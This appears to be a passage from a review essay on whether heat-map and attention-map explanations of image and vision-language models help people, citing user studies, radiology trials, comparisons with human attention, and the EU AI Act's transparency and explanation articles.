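*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on 950 online participants. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird, a Grad-CAM map and the classifier's prediction without the species name, then judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 72% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones.

In a harder task, participants saw one photograph with four possible answers, each with its own map. They chose the answer they thought was correct and the one they thought the classifier had given. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with Grad-CAM, in per cent.

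| Photographs | Classifier was | Found the correct answer | Found the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Right | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Birds | Wrong | 26.4 | 53.6 |
| Everyday objects | Right | 51.2 | 48.0 |
| Everyday objects | Wrong | 30.0 | 35.6 |

When the classifier misidentified a bird, participants could often tell which answer it had chosen, but they identified the correct answer barely more often than chance. The maps therefore gave them some information about the classifier's choice but did not help them see that it was wrong.

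Many attention maps cannot distinguish between a model's possible answers. Attention rollout does not use the output, so it gives the same map for all four answers. A map read from the last prompt token is also the same for all four, because the model computes those weights before it chooses an answer.

Participants' confidence in a prediction was almost uncorrelated with how well the map located the object. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. This criticism does not apply to the four-way choice, which has a correct answer.

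Both studies used non-expert participants and models that are now long out of date. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its model answers questions about documents and shows a heat map for the question and a rectangle around the answer. Participants reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and they could usually work out the correct answer from the explanation alone.

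Documents suit this test well because the answer is printed on the page, so a reader can check it by looking inside the rectangle. This makes the display useful whether or not it shows how the model arrived at the answer. A passenger can't check a decision to brake in the same way, because the correct action isn't written anywhere in the street.

### Doctors and heat maps

Radiology offers the most evidence on whether maps improve decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heat maps or similar displays. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the AI got wrong. Of those six, two found a benefit and two found harm.

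The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but this count overstates how much the explanations helped. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, which raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant increase, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong.

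When 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during their normal hospital work, they did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In another experiment, with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The experimenters had designed those maps by hand, so an unfaithful explanation method cannot have caused the result.

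By contrast, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they read 912 scans without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Some of the improvement may be due to seeing each scan twice, because the map always came second. A bright spot also shows that the model flagged something there, so the map may have helped by revealing the model's prediction rather than by explaining it.

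Adding words to a visual explanation does not remove the risk of misplaced trust. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a marked region with a written report to the other explanations. Across all the methods, half of them still trusted false diagnoses. This may be because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without judging its content, as research cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests. If so, the heat maps that *Attention Without Grounding* calls "reassuring but not faithful" would be especially risky.

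Maps that look wrong can also reduce trust in a model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), radiologists complained that the maps for a model that diagnoses muscle disease were too broad and often marked the wrong places. Five of the seven clinicians fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their distrust may have been justified, but a map that looks wrong to a clinician can still accurately show what the model relied on.

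Other kinds of explanation may work better. In the largest randomised study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 118 participants each saw either one of two kinds of heat map or counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to differ for the model to change its answer. The group with counterfactuals reported better understanding and more satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and much of the comparison relied on questionnaires.

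### Do people and models look at the same places?

Researchers can evaluate an attention map by comparing it with a map of where people look, rather than by asking people to use it. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), online workers saw a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and sharpened as few regions as they could while still allowing someone else to answer. Other people then answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened photographs, nearly as many as from the originals (80.0%). The workers' maps therefore show which regions people consider sufficient to answer the question, which is not quite the same as where they looked.

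Maps from different people had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with one another, while the best model's attention maps had a correlation of only 0.26 with the human maps. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question in mind scored 0.50, mainly because its maps and the human maps both favoured the centre of the picture. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the program's score fell to −0.06 and the model's to 0.11.

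Shen used the same human maps to test GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and ran deletion and insertion tests that changed up to 30% of the image patches. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Map | Rank correlation with human maps | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
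| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The human maps did best in both tests, although the people who made them had never seen the model. This is the strongest argument for judging attention maps by how closely they match human attention. People and models often need the same evidence to answer a question, so a map that matches human attention has a good chance of showing the evidence the model used.

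But a map of human attention would look the same if the model had ignored the picture, so it cannot show that a particular model relied on something else. A model can also have good reason to rely on parts of the picture that people don't focus on. For example, Qwen correctly answered "clay" when asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed. People had focused on the player, while GLIMPSE marked the orange surface and the court lines, which are better evidence.

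The score also depends heavily on the explanation method, ranging from −0.15 to 0.25 for the same model and pictures. Shen notes that earlier work with a different method and a different model had found −0.20 and concluded that VLMs attend to different regions from people. That low score may have been due to faulty maps.

A model's attention can also match human gaze closely without responding to the task as a person's does. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people who either described a picture or said what someone in it was paying attention to. They compared people's gaze with the attention maps of four small captioning models. Two models generated text with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and their maps matched human gaze 81% to 89% as well as people matched one another. The two that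 used transformers reached 47% to 74%. Yet the LSTM models' maps were diffuse and changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did, while the transformers' maps changed more.

A map is easier to use when it highlights the right region. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), ten participants rated how much a highlighted region helped them understand a step of a VLM's reasoning. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5 when the highlight was on the right region and 2.26 when it was not. But a highlight on the wrong region may be more useful to someone looking for faults, if the model really used that region.

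### What passengers, engineers and investigators need

A person in an automated car mainly needs to know whether the car has detected a hazard and what it is about to do. This matters most in a silent failure, when the automation fails without warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays for this situation in a driving simulator. Its statistical models suggest that the displays improved people's awareness of the situation, which in turn affected how they took over control. A heat map suits this purpose poorly because a bright spot on a pedestrian doesn't show that the car has recognised a person or intends to stop. Marking the pedestrian and drawing the planned path would be clearer, though this shows the car's outputs without explaining them.

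Time is another constraint. Raw attention maps take little extra time because the model computes the weights anyway, but better explanations take longer. GLIMPSE needs a backward pass through the model for every token of the answer. Ky and colleagues' approximate interaction score takes 11 seconds, during which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 165 metres.

People may also value explanations more than they should. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as automated driving. Participants would thus have given up more accuracy for explanations where errors are more dangerous, even though the explanations had done little to help them find errors.

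Engineers can work offline and repeat a scene thousands of times, so they can still use a fast but imperfect map to choose which regions or sensors to alter first, as long as they then make the change and measure the effect. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' results suggest that engineers should also study many of the model's past successes and failures, since people learned far more from feedback than from maps.

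An accident investigator has to explain a single event, often to people who disagree about who was at fault. Usually, the investigator mainly needs to know what the car would have done if something had been different, such as if the camera lens had been cleaner. A heat map saved during the crash can't show that. To rerun the scene with changes, the investigator needs the exact version of the model and the data from every sensor, including earlier frames. If the model's output varies from run to run, as Alpamayo-R1's does, the investigator also needs the random seed.

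### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act deal directly with explanations. One is *Article 13*, which the European Commission publishes in consolidated form. It requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where a deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The provider's instructions to the deployer must also describe, where applicable, any technical features that help to explain the output.

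The European Commission's *Article 86* covers people affected by a decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. These systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, but the article excludes those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the EU's data protection law comes first.

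The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as much of the AI in medical devices. High-risk systems in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

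Article 86 was not postponed, so under *Article 113* it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. People probably can't use the right before then.

Neither article directly covers an ordinary car's driving system. The Act leaves cars mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and lawmakers must take requirements such as those in Article 13 into account when they write new rules under those laws.

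Article 13 does not prescribe any technique, so a heat map could help a provider meet it. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, likewise treats explanation methods as one way to supply the required information. Article 13 doesn't mention faithfulness, but it requires the instructions to be complete, correct and clear. A provider that presented an untested attention map as the reason for an output would have difficulty meeting that standard. The instructions should at least state what the map measures and how it performed in tests.

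A heat map alone almost certainly could not satisfy Article 86. If an employer rejects an applicant after software has scored a CV and a recorded interview, a map could highlight a line of the CV and a few seconds of the recording, but it could not show whether they counted for or against the applicant. It also could not show what part the score played in the rejection, because the employer's staff might have followed the score, weighed it against other evidence or ignored it.
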